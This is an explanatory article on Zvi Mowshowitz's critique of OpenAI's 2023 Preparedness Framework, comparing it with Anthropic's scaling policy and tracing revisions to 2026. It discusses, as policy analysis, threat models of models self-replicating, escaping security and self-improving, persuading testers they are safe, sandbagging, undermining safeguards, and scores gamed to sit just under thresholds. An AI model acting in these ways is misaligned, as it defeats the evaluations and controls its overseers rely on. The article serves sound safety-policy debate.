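# Zvi Mowshowitz's critique of OpenAI's beta Preparedness Framework (2023)

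## What OpenAI published in December 2023, and how Mowshowitz rated it beside Anthropic's policy

Since 2023, the companies that train the largest AI models have published policies on catastrophic risk. Each company names the dangerous abilities it will test its models for and promises precautions if it finds them. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dated 18 December, was OpenAI's first detailed policy of this kind. Three days later, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) reviewed it section by section in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. Mowshowitz is an American writer who covers AI at length on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, and cross-posts to LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers debate.

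Anthropic, a rival company founded by former OpenAI employees, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. On 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to bring him back and replace most of the directors who had removed him. The Preparedness Framework appeared a month later. It included a clause letting the board reverse the leadership's decisions, and the events of November gave readers reason to question whether the board could use that power in practice.

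### How the beta framework worked

OpenAI counted a risk as catastrophic if it could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severely harm or kill many people. It tracked these risks in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN); persuasion; and model autonomy, which is roughly a model's ability to act, gather resources and improve itself without a person directing each step. Under the framework, OpenAI's Preparedness team tests models and rates each one Low, Medium, High or Critical in every category. A short description of what a model can do sets the threshold for each level.

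A model's overall level is its highest level in any category, so a model that is Low in three categories and High in the fourth counts as High. OpenAI reasoned that abilities in different fields may not improve at the same pace, so a rule that required all of them to rise together would take effect too late.

The team tests each model before and after engineers add safety measures, or mitigations. To find the pre-mitigation level, it looks for the worst the model can do without them, using prompts designed to draw out dangerous abilities and copies fine-tuned (trained a little further) for particular kinds of misuse. Mitigations can include training the model to refuse certain requests, removing dangerous material from its training data or letting only trusted customers use it. The team then runs the same evaluations on the mitigated version to find the post-mitigation level. Both levels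 go on a scorecard, which has a row for each risk category and one more for "unknown unknowns", risks that nobody has yet thought to track.

Three rules, which OpenAI called safety baselines, depend on these levels. The rule about protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone can copy to get the model itself) uses the level before mitigations, while the rules about release and further development use the level after mitigations.

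| Level | If the model has it before mitigations | If the model still has it after mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Low or Medium | No extra duty | OpenAI may release the model and develop it further |
| High | OpenAI must harden its security against theft of the weights | OpenAI may develop the model further but may not release it |
| Critical | The same, and OpenAI needs dependable evidence that the model will not start Critical-level tasks unless told to | OpenAI may do neither, apart from work that makes the model safer |

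Suppose OpenAI is training a model, M. At an early checkpoint, M is Medium in cybersecurity and persuasion and Low in the other two categories. That makes it Medium overall, and no baseline stops training. The team tests again once M's effective compute has doubled. (Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, so if a new method gets the same result from half the computation, a run that uses it counts double.) In this test, a fine-tuned copy of M gives real help with a biological weapon to someone who has taken only an introductory course. M is now High in CBRN and therefore High overall.

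OpenAI may continue training M but can't release it in its current form. It should already have tightened security, because the baselines apply to forecast levels as well as measured ones. Engineers then train M to refuse questions about dangerous pathogens and to refer biologists with a legitimate need to a vetting scheme. The team repeats the CBRN tests on this version. If M now scores Medium, OpenAI can release it with those mitigations in place, but if it still scores High, OpenAI can only use it internally.

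Then somebody finds a much better way of prompting M, and revised projections show its successor reaching Critical in cybersecurity within six months, when training finishes. The framework includes almost exactly this case as a worked example. Training has to stop until mitigations are ready that will keep the post-mitigation level at High or below. Mowshowitz objected strongly to letting mitigations count here. The team can't order any of these steps, because it reports to an internal advisory group and the chief executive decides.

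### Mowshowitz's verdict

Mowshowitz had not expected much from OpenAI. Shortly before, in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, he had reviewed the safety policies that companies set out around the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. OpenAI then had only a statement it called a Risk-Informed Development Policy. He complained that it committed the company to nothing, because it contained no numbers and no explanation of which findings would lead to which actions.

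The beta framework addressed much of that complaint, as Mowshowitz acknowledged. He opened and closed his review with the same list of takeaways, which included both praise and criticism. He was very happy that the framework existed and that OpenAI had labelled it a beta, open to revision, and he wrote that it had exceeded his expectations. But he found the document vague in several places. The Critical thresholds seemed too high to him ("if you get this wrong all could be lost"), as did the High threshold for autonomy. He also criticised the framework for relying on OpenAI to honour its spirit and not game the measurements.

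The vagueness shows in the scorecard, which OpenAI labelled a mock-up, and in the sample tests under it, which have "X%" wherever a result or pass mark would go. OpenAI also described its thresholds as speculative. Mowshowitz wanted a real scorecard for GPT-4 Turbo, then the company's newest model, so he filled one in himself on a scale from 1 (Low) to 4 (Critical). He guessed 2.1 for cybersecurity, 1.7 with a question mark for CBRN, 1.5 for persuasion and 1.8 for autonomy.

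His point about spirit is that a company in a hurry to release a model can keep adjusting it until it scores just under the threshold, while leaving the underlying danger more or less unchanged. He also argued that a small team of honest testers, however skilled, will not get out of a model everything that the whole internet will after release, so OpenAI should set its thresholds some distance below the abilities it actually fears. The framework directs the team to test for the "worst known case", which helps with carelessness but not with what the team hasn't discovered.

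Mowshowitz wrote that he was happy that "we can talk price". The phrase comes from an old joke in which somebody accepts an indecent proposal for a fortune, is insulted by a much smaller offer, and is told that the principle is already settled and only the price is left to haggle over. Here, the principle is that there is a level of ability at which a company should withhold a model, and one at which it should stop training it. Once OpenAI had written such levels down, Mowshowitz could argue that one was too high and propose another. He considered this progress over arguing about whether to have limits at all, though he noted that the two sides were often still far apart on where to set them.

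Mowshowitz also objected that OpenAI would count mitigations when deciding whether to continue training, and that its chief executive would make the decisions. Lowering every threshold would not have changed either.

### The comparison with Anthropic

Anthropic (2023) built its policy on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. A chess program is ASL-1. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, which covers models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are not yet much practical use to an attacker. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Each level has one set of safety measures for storing a model and another for deploying it. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 but promised to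 do so before training any ASL-3 model.

Mowshowitz preferred OpenAI's name, "Preparedness Framework", to Anthropic's "Responsible Scaling Policy". He had argued in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* that nobody had yet shown anything close to a responsible policy on which models to train, so the word "responsible" assumed what a company still had to demonstrate. He would accept "Conditional Pause Commitments", among other replacements. He also quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying that the name implies that responsible scaling is possible and that a lab's normal course is to keep scaling. METR, the evaluation group that had advised Anthropic and was then called ARC Evals, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that an RSP specifies what level of ability a developer "is prepared to handle safely". Mowshowitz wanted the word "claims" added to that definition.

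The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, also thought "Preparedness Framework" was a clearer name than "Responsible Scaling Policy" (RSP). But its *Scaling AI Safely* describes OpenAI's framework as structurally similar to METR's outline of an RSP, so readers can't tell from the names which policy is stricter.

Mowshowitz called it great that OpenAI would evaluate at every doubling of effective compute, whereas Anthropic committed only to every fourfold increase. His numbers are right, but he left out two other parts of Anthropic's rule. Anthropic also promised to test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools, which can arrive without a big new training run. And it aimed for a 6x safety buffer, so that a model that only just triggered its evaluations would still need about six times as much effective compute to reach the level that worried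 Anthropic.

Anthropic's fourfold rule is safer on paper than OpenAI's twofold rule because Anthropic includes a buffer. Let *T* be the effective compute at which a model would first trigger a warning if tested, and suppose the last test happened just before *T*, which is the worst case. Anthropic would test again at just under 4*T*. With the buffer, the dangerous level is at 6*T*, so Anthropic would catch the model while it was still below that level by a factor of about 1.5. OpenAI would test again sooner, at just under 2*T*, but it stated no buffer. If its test marks the dangerous level itself, the model may have almost twice the compute it needed to reach that level by the time anyone finds out.

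In OpenAI's defense, it promised to test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in ability, with every doubling of compute as the minimum. It also promised forecasts, which could serve as a buffer if they were good. More importantly, the 6x figure is reliable only if abilities grow smoothly with compute, and Mowshowitz had already said in the companion post that he didn't trust that assumption. If a dangerous ability can appear suddenly, a sixfold gap in compute is not a reliable margin, and more frequent tests are worth having. Anthropic itself acknowledged that higher safety levels might require testing at every doubling.

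Anthropic later conceded part of this in an October 2024 review of the policy's first year, which it keeps in the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026). It found that the evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the 6x buffer, and that its techniques couldn't make confident predictions about buffers anyway. It had relied on observation and rough estimates, and it judged the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. The rewritten policy kept the fourfold interval but, as *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* recounts, extended the three months to six, on the grounds that the shorter deadline had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly.

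Anthropic had made stronger commitments to pause than OpenAI. It committed to pause scaling or delay releases whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to meet the safety procedures for the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a shorter statement of its position, calls this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. Anthropic said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. If a model turned out to have already passed the next level, the company would immediately lock down the weights and call in senior executives to decide whether to delete them. OpenAI's framework bars the development of models above High, but OpenAI wrote in it that pausing would be a last resort and included no financial preparation or procedure for deleting a model.

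Mowshowitz gave Anthropic a good deal of credit for this, especially for the finances. But he thought the training pause was weak, because Anthropic could end one mostly by improving its security, which it could do whenever it liked. No finding about a model's abilities would by itself keep training stopped. He is mostly right about the text. The ASL-3 measures required before training are protecting the weights, restricting who knows the training methods, and defining ASL-4. Anthropic did warn that higher levels might require research breakthroughs, including positive evidence that a model is safe, and a company can't produce breakthroughs at will. But it hadn't yet defined those levels, and Mowshowitz called such passages IOUs.

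In the companion post, Mowshowitz ranked Anthropic's policies first and OpenAI's a clear second. He asked whether the argument with Anthropic was now about degree rather than principle, and answered "Maybe." After reading the beta framework, he rated the two companies closer together. He thought both had now produced detailed documents with real and costly commitments, but that neither document was adequate, though neither company had claimed that it was. He had also explained that he was reading Anthropic's policy as if he did not trust the company, because the people carrying it out would be under great pressure and other firms might copy it.

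### What happened to the two commitments

OpenAI dropped the doubling rule in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which ties testing to new or changed deployments of a model and sets no compute interval. In the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised clearer guidance on how it evaluates its models. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found almost nothing in the new text about the evaluations themselves and referred readers to the reports that OpenAI publishes with each model. The second version may also be replaced. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that another rewrite was under way.

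Anthropic's promise to pause lasted until 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy took effect. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call it the policy's most significant update. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is organised around a published roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that the abandoned commitments included the one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic argued that stopping on principle would not make the world safer if its rivals carried on.

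Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, argued for the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he asked people to treat these policies as "works in progress rather than sacred cows". Some readers evidently wondered whether Anthropic could still pause at all. In April 2026 Anthropic added a clarification that it can still pause development whenever it considers that appropriate, even where the policy doesn't require it, as any company can without a policy.

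## The four risk categories and where their danger thresholds were set

Whether OpenAI may release a model or keep training it depends on how the company defines High and Critical. The table shortens OpenAI's (2023) definitions, which are a sentence or two long for each level in each category. An exploit is a working method of attacking a software flaw, and a zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

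| Category | A model is High if it can | A model is Critical if it can |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | develop high-value exploits against well-defended systems without human help, or carry out a whole attack from a detailed strategy | develop zero-day exploits of every severity in all software projects without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended systems from a general goal |
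| CBRN | enable an expert to develop a new threat, or help someone with basic training (an introductory biology course, say) to create a threat | enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or help anyone to create a known one, or make one from start to finish through connected equipment |
| Persuasion | persuade as effectively as "a country-wide change agent" | get almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their own interest |
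| Model autonomy | do open-ended, novel machine-learning work on a production codebase that is a significant step towards self-improvement | survive and copy itself in the wild at a profit with minimal instruction, or escape past current security, or do AI research entirely on its own |

### Cybersecurity

Mowshowitz thought these thresholds were relatively good, except that High was set almost as high as Critical. A model is rated High if it can find serious flaws by itself or carry out a detailed attack plan. He pointed out that a model that can do both is most of the way to Critical. He was confident that Critical wasn't too low, so he inferred that High was probably too high.

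In his other argument, which doesn't depend on the distance between the levels, Mowshowitz imagined a GPT-5 that let large numbers of people with ordinary technical skill carry out high-value attacks that had been beyond them, but only with some human input. OpenAI's High level requires the model to work without human intervention, so this model could score Medium and OpenAI could release it. Mowshowitz agreed with GPT-4's answer that it wasn't obvious whether releasing it would be responsible. The example shows a gap in the High threshold, since an attacker can do plenty of damage with a tool that needs supervision.

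The Critical threshold referred to "all software projects", which, read literally, would exclude a model that failed on one obscure program. Mowshowitz proposed "a majority of" or "a substantial percentage" instead. OpenAI changed the phrase to "many hardened real-world critical systems" in the second version, which is close to what he had asked for. He also wanted to insert "many" before "hardened targets" in the condition about new attack strategies, but OpenAI left that condition unchanged. He had paraphrased it as "all hardened targets", but the original has no "all", so his edit would, if anything, have made the condition harder to meet.

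OpenAI also widened the High level to cover any model that removes the bottlenecks to running cyberattacks at scale, for example through full automation, so Mowshowitz's imaginary GPT-5 might now qualify. Mowshowitz called the cybersecurity thresholds "reworded but essentially unchanged" in his review of the new text, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, which understates both edits.

Mowshowitz wrote in 2023 that High and Critical often seemed close "in time or ability", and in cybersecurity there are now dates to check this against. OpenAI judged its coding model GPT-5.2-Codex below High but expected models to reach it soon. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the next model on 5 February, describes that model as the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity.

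OpenAI was being cautious, and said only that it couldn't rule High out. GPT-5.3-Codex had passed three kinds of test: professional-level hacking puzzles, attacks on real flaws in web applications, and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. But OpenAI regarded passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for High. The model's lead over its predecessor was also sometimes small, such as 90% to 87% on the web-application test. Sam Altman was more definite in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling it the first model that "hits 'high'". In Irregular's outside evaluation, *Model Evaluation*, the model completed none of the full attack scenarios.

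On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. By 1 September, it was sure that Astra had. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had built a chain of exploits that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It had also gone from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections (*Safety overview*, 2026).

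The two "cannot rule out" announcements came 183 days apart, and the firm Critical rating came 208 days after the first High treatment. If GPT-5.3-Codex wasn't High, as Irregular's result might suggest, the true interval is shorter. These intervals use the 2025 thresholds, though, and a model that can break many hardened systems may fall well short of breaking all software. With that caveat, Mowshowitz was right about cybersecurity, because six or seven months is very little time to develop defences against a new class of attack.

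### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats

Mowshowitz called the CBRN thresholds "a bit of a mess", though he didn't think they were obviously too high or too low. Two of the Critical conditions nearly repeat High ones. A model is High if it can help someone who has taken an introductory course, and Critical if it can help anyone. But Mowshowitz guessed that a few billion people could get through the relevant parts of that course in six months with GPT-4 and a digital textbook. A model is also High if it enables an expert to develop a new threat, and Critical if that threat is highly dangerous. He expected that a dedicated expert who could develop the first kind of threat could also develop the second. He wanted OpenAI to put each pair at a single level. He saw a clearly separate step only when a model could make the weapon itself, using connected equipment.

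Mowshowitz is more convincing about the experts than about the students. OpenAI described a weak new threat as a leading indicator of catastrophic ones, which is close to his point. But six months of study is a real obstacle for an impatient attacker, and OpenAI was trying to measure how accessible these weapons become.

Gunn, a biologist with a PhD, was much harsher. In a thread that Mowshowitz summarised, Gunn claimed that the proposed evaluation process was nonsense and seemed to have had no input from scientists. Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had to address the specific criticisms but found the verdict too severe. He thought Gunn was asking whether a scientist could run the procedure now and learn anything useful, a test the beta wasn't yet meant to pass. This is a fair defence of a draft, but it also means that in December 2023 nobody outside OpenAI could say what result would get a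 model rated High.

In the second version, OpenAI kept one member of each pair. High now means giving novices with a basic technical background meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could have done with 2021 tools. Critical means enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole engineering process without people. Mowshowitz responded, "Sold!" He also accepted OpenAI moving nuclear and radiological threats to a new list of "research categories", which it studies without setting High and Critical levels, because he considered biology by far the biggest danger of the four.

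The tidier text has a drawback that Mowshowitz didn't mention. A model that enables an expert to develop a new but fairly weak threat used to be rated High. It now meets neither the High nor the Critical definition, so OpenAI no longer has that early warning.

The High and Critical levels also seem further apart in biology than in cybersecurity. OpenAI was already treating earlier GPT-5 models as High in biology before February 2026, and when it announced Astra in September, it reported a Critical rating only in cybersecurity.

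### Persuasion

Mowshowitz marked the persuasion category "incomplete". OpenAI hadn't explained what a "country-wide change agent" was, and he took it to mean the people and groups who change minds at scale. He wanted OpenAI to specify how many people the model should be able to persuade, of what, and under what conditions. He also thought comparisons with newspaper articles left out a lot. A model might tailor its case to one person, use voice and images, or spend months persuading someone. It might also resort to blackmail, seduction or faked popularity, and testers would miss all of these tactics unless they looked for them.

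Mowshowitz objected that testers might not be able to detect the Critical level of persuasion, since a model that can convince almost anyone of almost anything can convince them that it isn't Critical. Testers can check a cybersecurity exploit by seeing whether it runs, but they have to measure persuasion through human judgement, which the model can influence. He urged OpenAI to consider deleting such a model, because no conversation with it would be safe. His argument implies that OpenAI couldn't safely wait to confirm that it had such a model, though it doesn't show that one is possible.

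Mowshowitz also doubted one of OpenAI's sample results, in which mitigations cut a model's persuasiveness from the level of a reputable op-ed to that of a low-quality article. If engineers had only taught the model to refuse political requests, it could still persuade people of other things. He suggested testing it on harmless topics that wouldn't trigger a refusal, since a model that can persuade people to keep a gratitude journal can probably also persuade them to drink Coca-Cola.

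OpenAI removed the persuasion category in 2025. The framework's second version tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what earlier tools allowed, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit these criteria, but didn't say which one it failed, and argued that many of its dangers need society-wide solutions. It said it would instead rely on usage rules against political manipulation and on investigations of misuse.

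Mowshowitz was "definitely not okay with" the removal of persuasion. He had counted it among the framework's best features, partly because other companies' policies lacked it. He guessed that it had failed the last criterion, since people can in principle change their minds back. He objected that they may not want to, because the model will have persuaded them not to. The removal also fits poorly with OpenAI's 2023 description of a Critical persuader as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states", which is hard to call less than severe.

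There is now much better evidence on how persuasive models are. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 participants, not counting the human persuaders. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared each change with that of a control group who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

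Ordinary online workers moved opinion by 4.7 percentage points, and AI moved it by 8.2 points more. Professional canvassers managed 6.9 points and elite debaters 8.3, and AI beat them by 5.9 and 4.6 points respectively. The debaters still trailed the AI after eight hours of practice with a coaching tool built around it. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

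OpenAI's Medium level included one-to-one conversation with "a typical randomly-assigned individual". The online workers are a good match for that, and AI moved opinion more than twice as far as they did, so AI is clearly above Medium in text. The evidence for High is serious but not conclusive. OpenAI had defined persuasive ability by the level of human persuasion that a model could provide at almost no cost, and these systems outdid professionals one to one. But a national campaigner also has a reputation and a following, which a text chat with a stranger doesn't test. Hackenburg and colleagues add that 14 minutes of sustained attention is hard to get outside a paid survey.

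These results are nowhere near the Critical threshold, which requires persuading "almost anyone" to act against their interests. Among people who began opposed to the position, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to AI, against 24–34% with the various human groups. That 48% is impressive, but it isn't "almost anyone", and giving some pennies to a children's charity hardly goes against a person's interests. Among participants the researchers reached again, after a median of ten months, AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

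The AI's advantage seems to have come more from how much it said than from the exotic techniques that worried Mowshowitz. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues did find some support for his fear that people won't notice what is happening to them. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

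### Model autonomy

Mowshowitz thought autonomy was probably the most important category, and he disagreed with OpenAI's levels for it more than for any other. He called all three Critical conditions "five-alarm fires". A model that can survive, copy itself and make money without detailed instructions might already be impossible to stop once it got out. If a model can get past current security, OpenAI should worry that it has already escaped. And a model that does AI research entirely on its own could begin improving itself, with each version building a better one. He wanted OpenAI to set all three conditions substantially lower, and would himself have halted development at High.

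OpenAI acknowledged that a model able to replicate or escape would be very difficult to control, and that fully autonomous AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion". It accepted further development at High because the improvements might be bounded and the model would still need computing power that people controlled. OpenAI therefore set its limit on development at a point where, by its own account, it might no longer be able to stop the model. This is the best supported of Mowshowitz's objections to the thresholds because it relies on no assumption that OpenAI rejected.

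In 2025 OpenAI split the category up, keeping AI self-improvement as a tracked category with new definitions. A model is High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It is Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. In OpenAI's example, the step from its o1 model to o3 would take about four weeks.

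In 2023, a single twofold efficiency gain that a model found and checked by itself could have been enough for Critical. OpenAI had therefore raised the threshold, while Mowshowitz wanted it lowered. He calculated that if "several months" means three and each generation takes four weeks, OpenAI would be about three generations further on by the time it knew it had crossed the line, and probably four or more, because each new model would speed up the next. OpenAI labels this test a lagging indicator, and Mowshowitz reported hearing that it was only a backstop. That leaves "superhuman research scientist" as the main test, which he also considered much too late.

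OpenAI made autonomous replication a research category because it said its account of the threat wasn't yet mature enough. Mowshowitz disagreed, citing RepliBench, a new benchmark for the skills involved, as evidence that models were already close. He suggested keeping the 2023 wording as the Critical level and defining High as the same feat with explicit instructions. OpenAI's listed response to replication is to make it a tracked category, and it has no threshold levels until that happens.

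### Scores, and the risks nobody has listed

The thresholds can also miss dangers that arise from a combination of categories. The day after publication, another early reader withdrew most of his praise for the framework because he thought a system could plausibly kill everyone without reaching Critical in any category. A model rated High in both cybersecurity and autonomy might combine the two to do more harm than either rating suggests. OpenAI acknowledged that its categories were likely to interact, but a model's overall level is only the highest of its separate levels.

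OpenAI said the list was almost certainly incomplete. It described the four categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for the catastrophes it could reasonably envision, and promised to keep looking for others. Mowshowitz liked that passage but replied that several Critical thresholds were well above where he would put a minimal tripwire. He proposed one or two further categories for a model's general intelligence and economic value, because competition could push companies and governments to hand decisions over to a very useful model and take people out of the loop, even if the model might never help anyone build a weapon. He also wanted a measure for unknown unknowns.

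His scores for GPT-4 Turbo show how this might work. The four already given ranged from 1.5 for persuasion to 2.1 for cybersecurity, and he gave it 2.2 for unknown unknowns, the risks nobody has identified. These scores make the model Medium overall, with unknown unknowns contributing most to the rating.

The decimal scores show differences within each risk level that the labels don't. Mowshowitz labelled the model Low in both persuasion and autonomy, although its 1.8 in autonomy was close to Medium. More importantly, a later model could rise from 2.1 to 2.9 in cybersecurity and still be Medium, and so releasable. He was mostly comfortable with releasing a model that had just reached Medium, but definitely not one that had just missed High. However, he gave no method for assigning the scores, and it's hard to see what test would separate a 2.2 from a 1.9 in unknown unknowns. Without such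 tests, the scores are precise expressions of judgement, which are useful in an argument but make a weak rule for releasing models.

OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels in 2025, saying they had played no operational part in its work. Mowshowitz conceded that every decent model was by then at least Medium and that everyone agreed Medium models could be released. He still regretted losing the scale, because it had helped people compare models and ask how dangerous Medium was.

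OpenAI also dropped the explicit category for unknown unknowns. It now reviews its list periodically and adds risks as it learns of them. This has led to new research categories, including sandbagging, where a model performs differently in tests than in real use, and models that undermine their own safeguards. Mowshowitz objected that a risk can't count until OpenAI identifies it. He thought this approach could work while people can anticipate everything a model might do, but expected it to fail with a model more capable than they are.

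## When a model must be held back or training must stop

The beta framework's three safety baselines depend on a model's overall scores before and after mitigations. On Mowshowitz's scale, High starts at 3 and Critical at 4. OpenAI may release a model only if its score after mitigations is below 3, and may develop it further only if that score is below 4. OpenAI must protect the model's weights once the score before mitigations reaches 3 or OpenAI forecasts that it will.

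None of these rules limits *B*, the risk score before mitigations. OpenAI could train a model whose *B* was Critical, and even release it, if mitigations lowered *A*, the score after mitigations, far enough. Most of Mowshowitz's objections concern *A*, which OpenAI produces itself and has commercial reasons to want low.

### Protecting the weights

The security rule uses *B* because a thief who copies the weights can train away the refusals and ignore every restriction on access. OpenAI wrote that hardening its security "might require" limiting access to a named list of people, running the model only in restricted environments, and giving information security a higher priority.

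Mowshowitz did not want to hear "might" or "may" about restricting access. He thought OpenAI should have done it several years earlier and should now do it right away. OpenAI led the field, so it had the most to lose from a theft, and the theft of even a GPT-5 that was safe to release would be bad for the company and eventually for everyone. For a model that could hack well or get around OpenAI's security, he considered an air gap (no connection to any outside network) the bare minimum.

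OpenAI's use of "might" is partly justified, since different dangers need different precautions. Mowshowitz was less worried about employees having access to a model that was dangerous only in CBRN. The framework also firmly requires OpenAI to harden security, though it leaves the methods open. But OpenAI's own security team decides what is enough, so an outsider couldn't tell whether the company had complied. In the second version, OpenAI required security controls that meet a "High standard" and moved the details to an appendix. Mowshowitz replied that OpenAI should already be taking most of these measures, before it had a dangerous model that someone could steal.

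### Releasing a model

Suppose a model scores 3.4 before mitigations. Its engineers might find a mitigation that works however a user phrases a dangerous request, and bring the score down to 2.0. Or they might fix just the failures that the tests found, retest, and repeat until the score reached 2.9. OpenAI could release the model in either case.

Mowshowitz could accept the first once OpenAI fixed parts of the scale. He compared the worst version of the second to "gradient descent on our metrics". Gradient descent trains a neural network by adjusting it in small steps to improve a score.

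OpenAI also suggested that restricting a model to trusted parties could count as a mitigation. Mowshowitz could accept that for CBRN and perhaps cybersecurity, where the danger depends largely on who uses the model. But a model that can manipulate people or escape is dangerous even when its users are honest, so he rejected the idea for persuasion and autonomy unless the group was very small and the precautions included something like an air gap.

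Mowshowitz's test of persuasion on harmless topics is one way to tell whether a model has become less able to persuade or is only refusing to. Some of OpenAI's sample tasks can't separate the two as clearly, because persuading someone to donate money or install an extension may be innocent or part of a scam, and the model may not have enough information to distinguish these cases.

In one of OpenAI's sample results, the mitigated model could no longer buy server space or complete any job on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace. Mowshowitz was curious what mitigation could remove these abilities so that better scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps) couldn't restore them.

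A model that is still persuasive on harmless topics could be safe to release if it refused every harmful request. Its safety would then depend entirely on those refusals, which users will start trying to break on the day of release. OpenAI openly accepted this position in 2025, when it wrote that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability".

Testers' oversights also tend to make both scores too low. Missing a clever way of prompting the model lowers *B*, and missing a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around refusals) lowers *A*. This is why Mowshowitz wanted a margin of safety in the thresholds. OpenAI accepted his premise in the second version of the framework, where it calls any single round of testing "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on a model's abilities. It said it takes this uncertainty into account but didn't say how large a margin it leaves.

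### Continuing to train a model

Mowshowitz's reply to the development rule began "No no no no no!" He argued that OpenAI should not count mitigations at the Critical level unless they were in force throughout training as well as afterwards. Customer vetting starts only at release, and refusals that engineers add to a finished model give no protection while a Critical model is still training. A model can act during training, for instance by writing and running code whose results the training process scores. If such a model could escape, or hack any computer on Earth, OpenAI would not know that training it further was safe.

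He also thought that stopping at Critical was too late, because by then OpenAI would have made what it feared. He wanted it to stop when further training could plausibly take *B* to Critical, whatever mitigations it had planned. If a model reached Critical anyway, he thought OpenAI should bring it back to a solidly High level, with no substantial risk of reaching Critical before the next checkpoint. Failing that, it should at least isolate the model and stop improving it. He suggested considering requirements to delete such a model and to alert the authorities.

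Suppose a model has *B* at 3.5, and OpenAI expects it to score between 3.7 and 4.1 at the next checkpoint. Under the beta framework, OpenAI can continue training if it will have good enough mitigations ready in time. Under Mowshowitz's rule, it has to stop at 3.5 and can't resume by improving the model's refusals. How often his rule would stop training depends heavily on the word "plausibly", which he didn't turn into a probability. When forecasts are poor, someone applying the rule cautiously could stop a great many training runs.

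Mowshowitz summarised OpenAI's plan as stopping when a model is Critical after mitigations, which is not entirely fair to the framework. OpenAI's duty begins when it forecasts that a model will reach Critical pre-mitigation risk. The mitigations must be ready by the time the model reaches that level in development, "let alone deployment". In the framework's worked example, OpenAI halts training because of a projection six months ahead. Mowshowitz had not overlooked the forecasting clauses, since he praised them elsewhere in his review.

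The remaining disagreement is about what a forecast should lead to. OpenAI uses it to set a deadline for mitigations, and once they are ready, training may take the model past the risk threshold. Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to use the forecast to keep the model from reaching that threshold at all. OpenAI also didn't say that only mitigations in force during training count, so in principle it could satisfy a rule about training by testing a finished model. The beta framework doesn't require OpenAI to go back to an earlier version, delete a model or alert the authorities.

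The beta framework requires evidence that a model won't start Critical-level tasks unless told to. That evidence would answer much of this, but Mowshowitz doubted that OpenAI could get it. He could imagine a model that was Critical in CBRN and safe unless provoked, but he found this much harder to imagine in the other categories, especially persuasion. Under another clause, OpenAI would continue capabilities work only if it could "reasonably assure" itself that this was safe. Mowshowitz conceded that this clause could cover a lot if OpenAI honoured its spirit, but he considered whether to continue the most important decision of all, and one where people easily fool themselves in the moment.

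### The second version

OpenAI dropped the post-mitigation score in 2025. It may now release a model rated High once it judges that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It must halt further development of a model rated Critical until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

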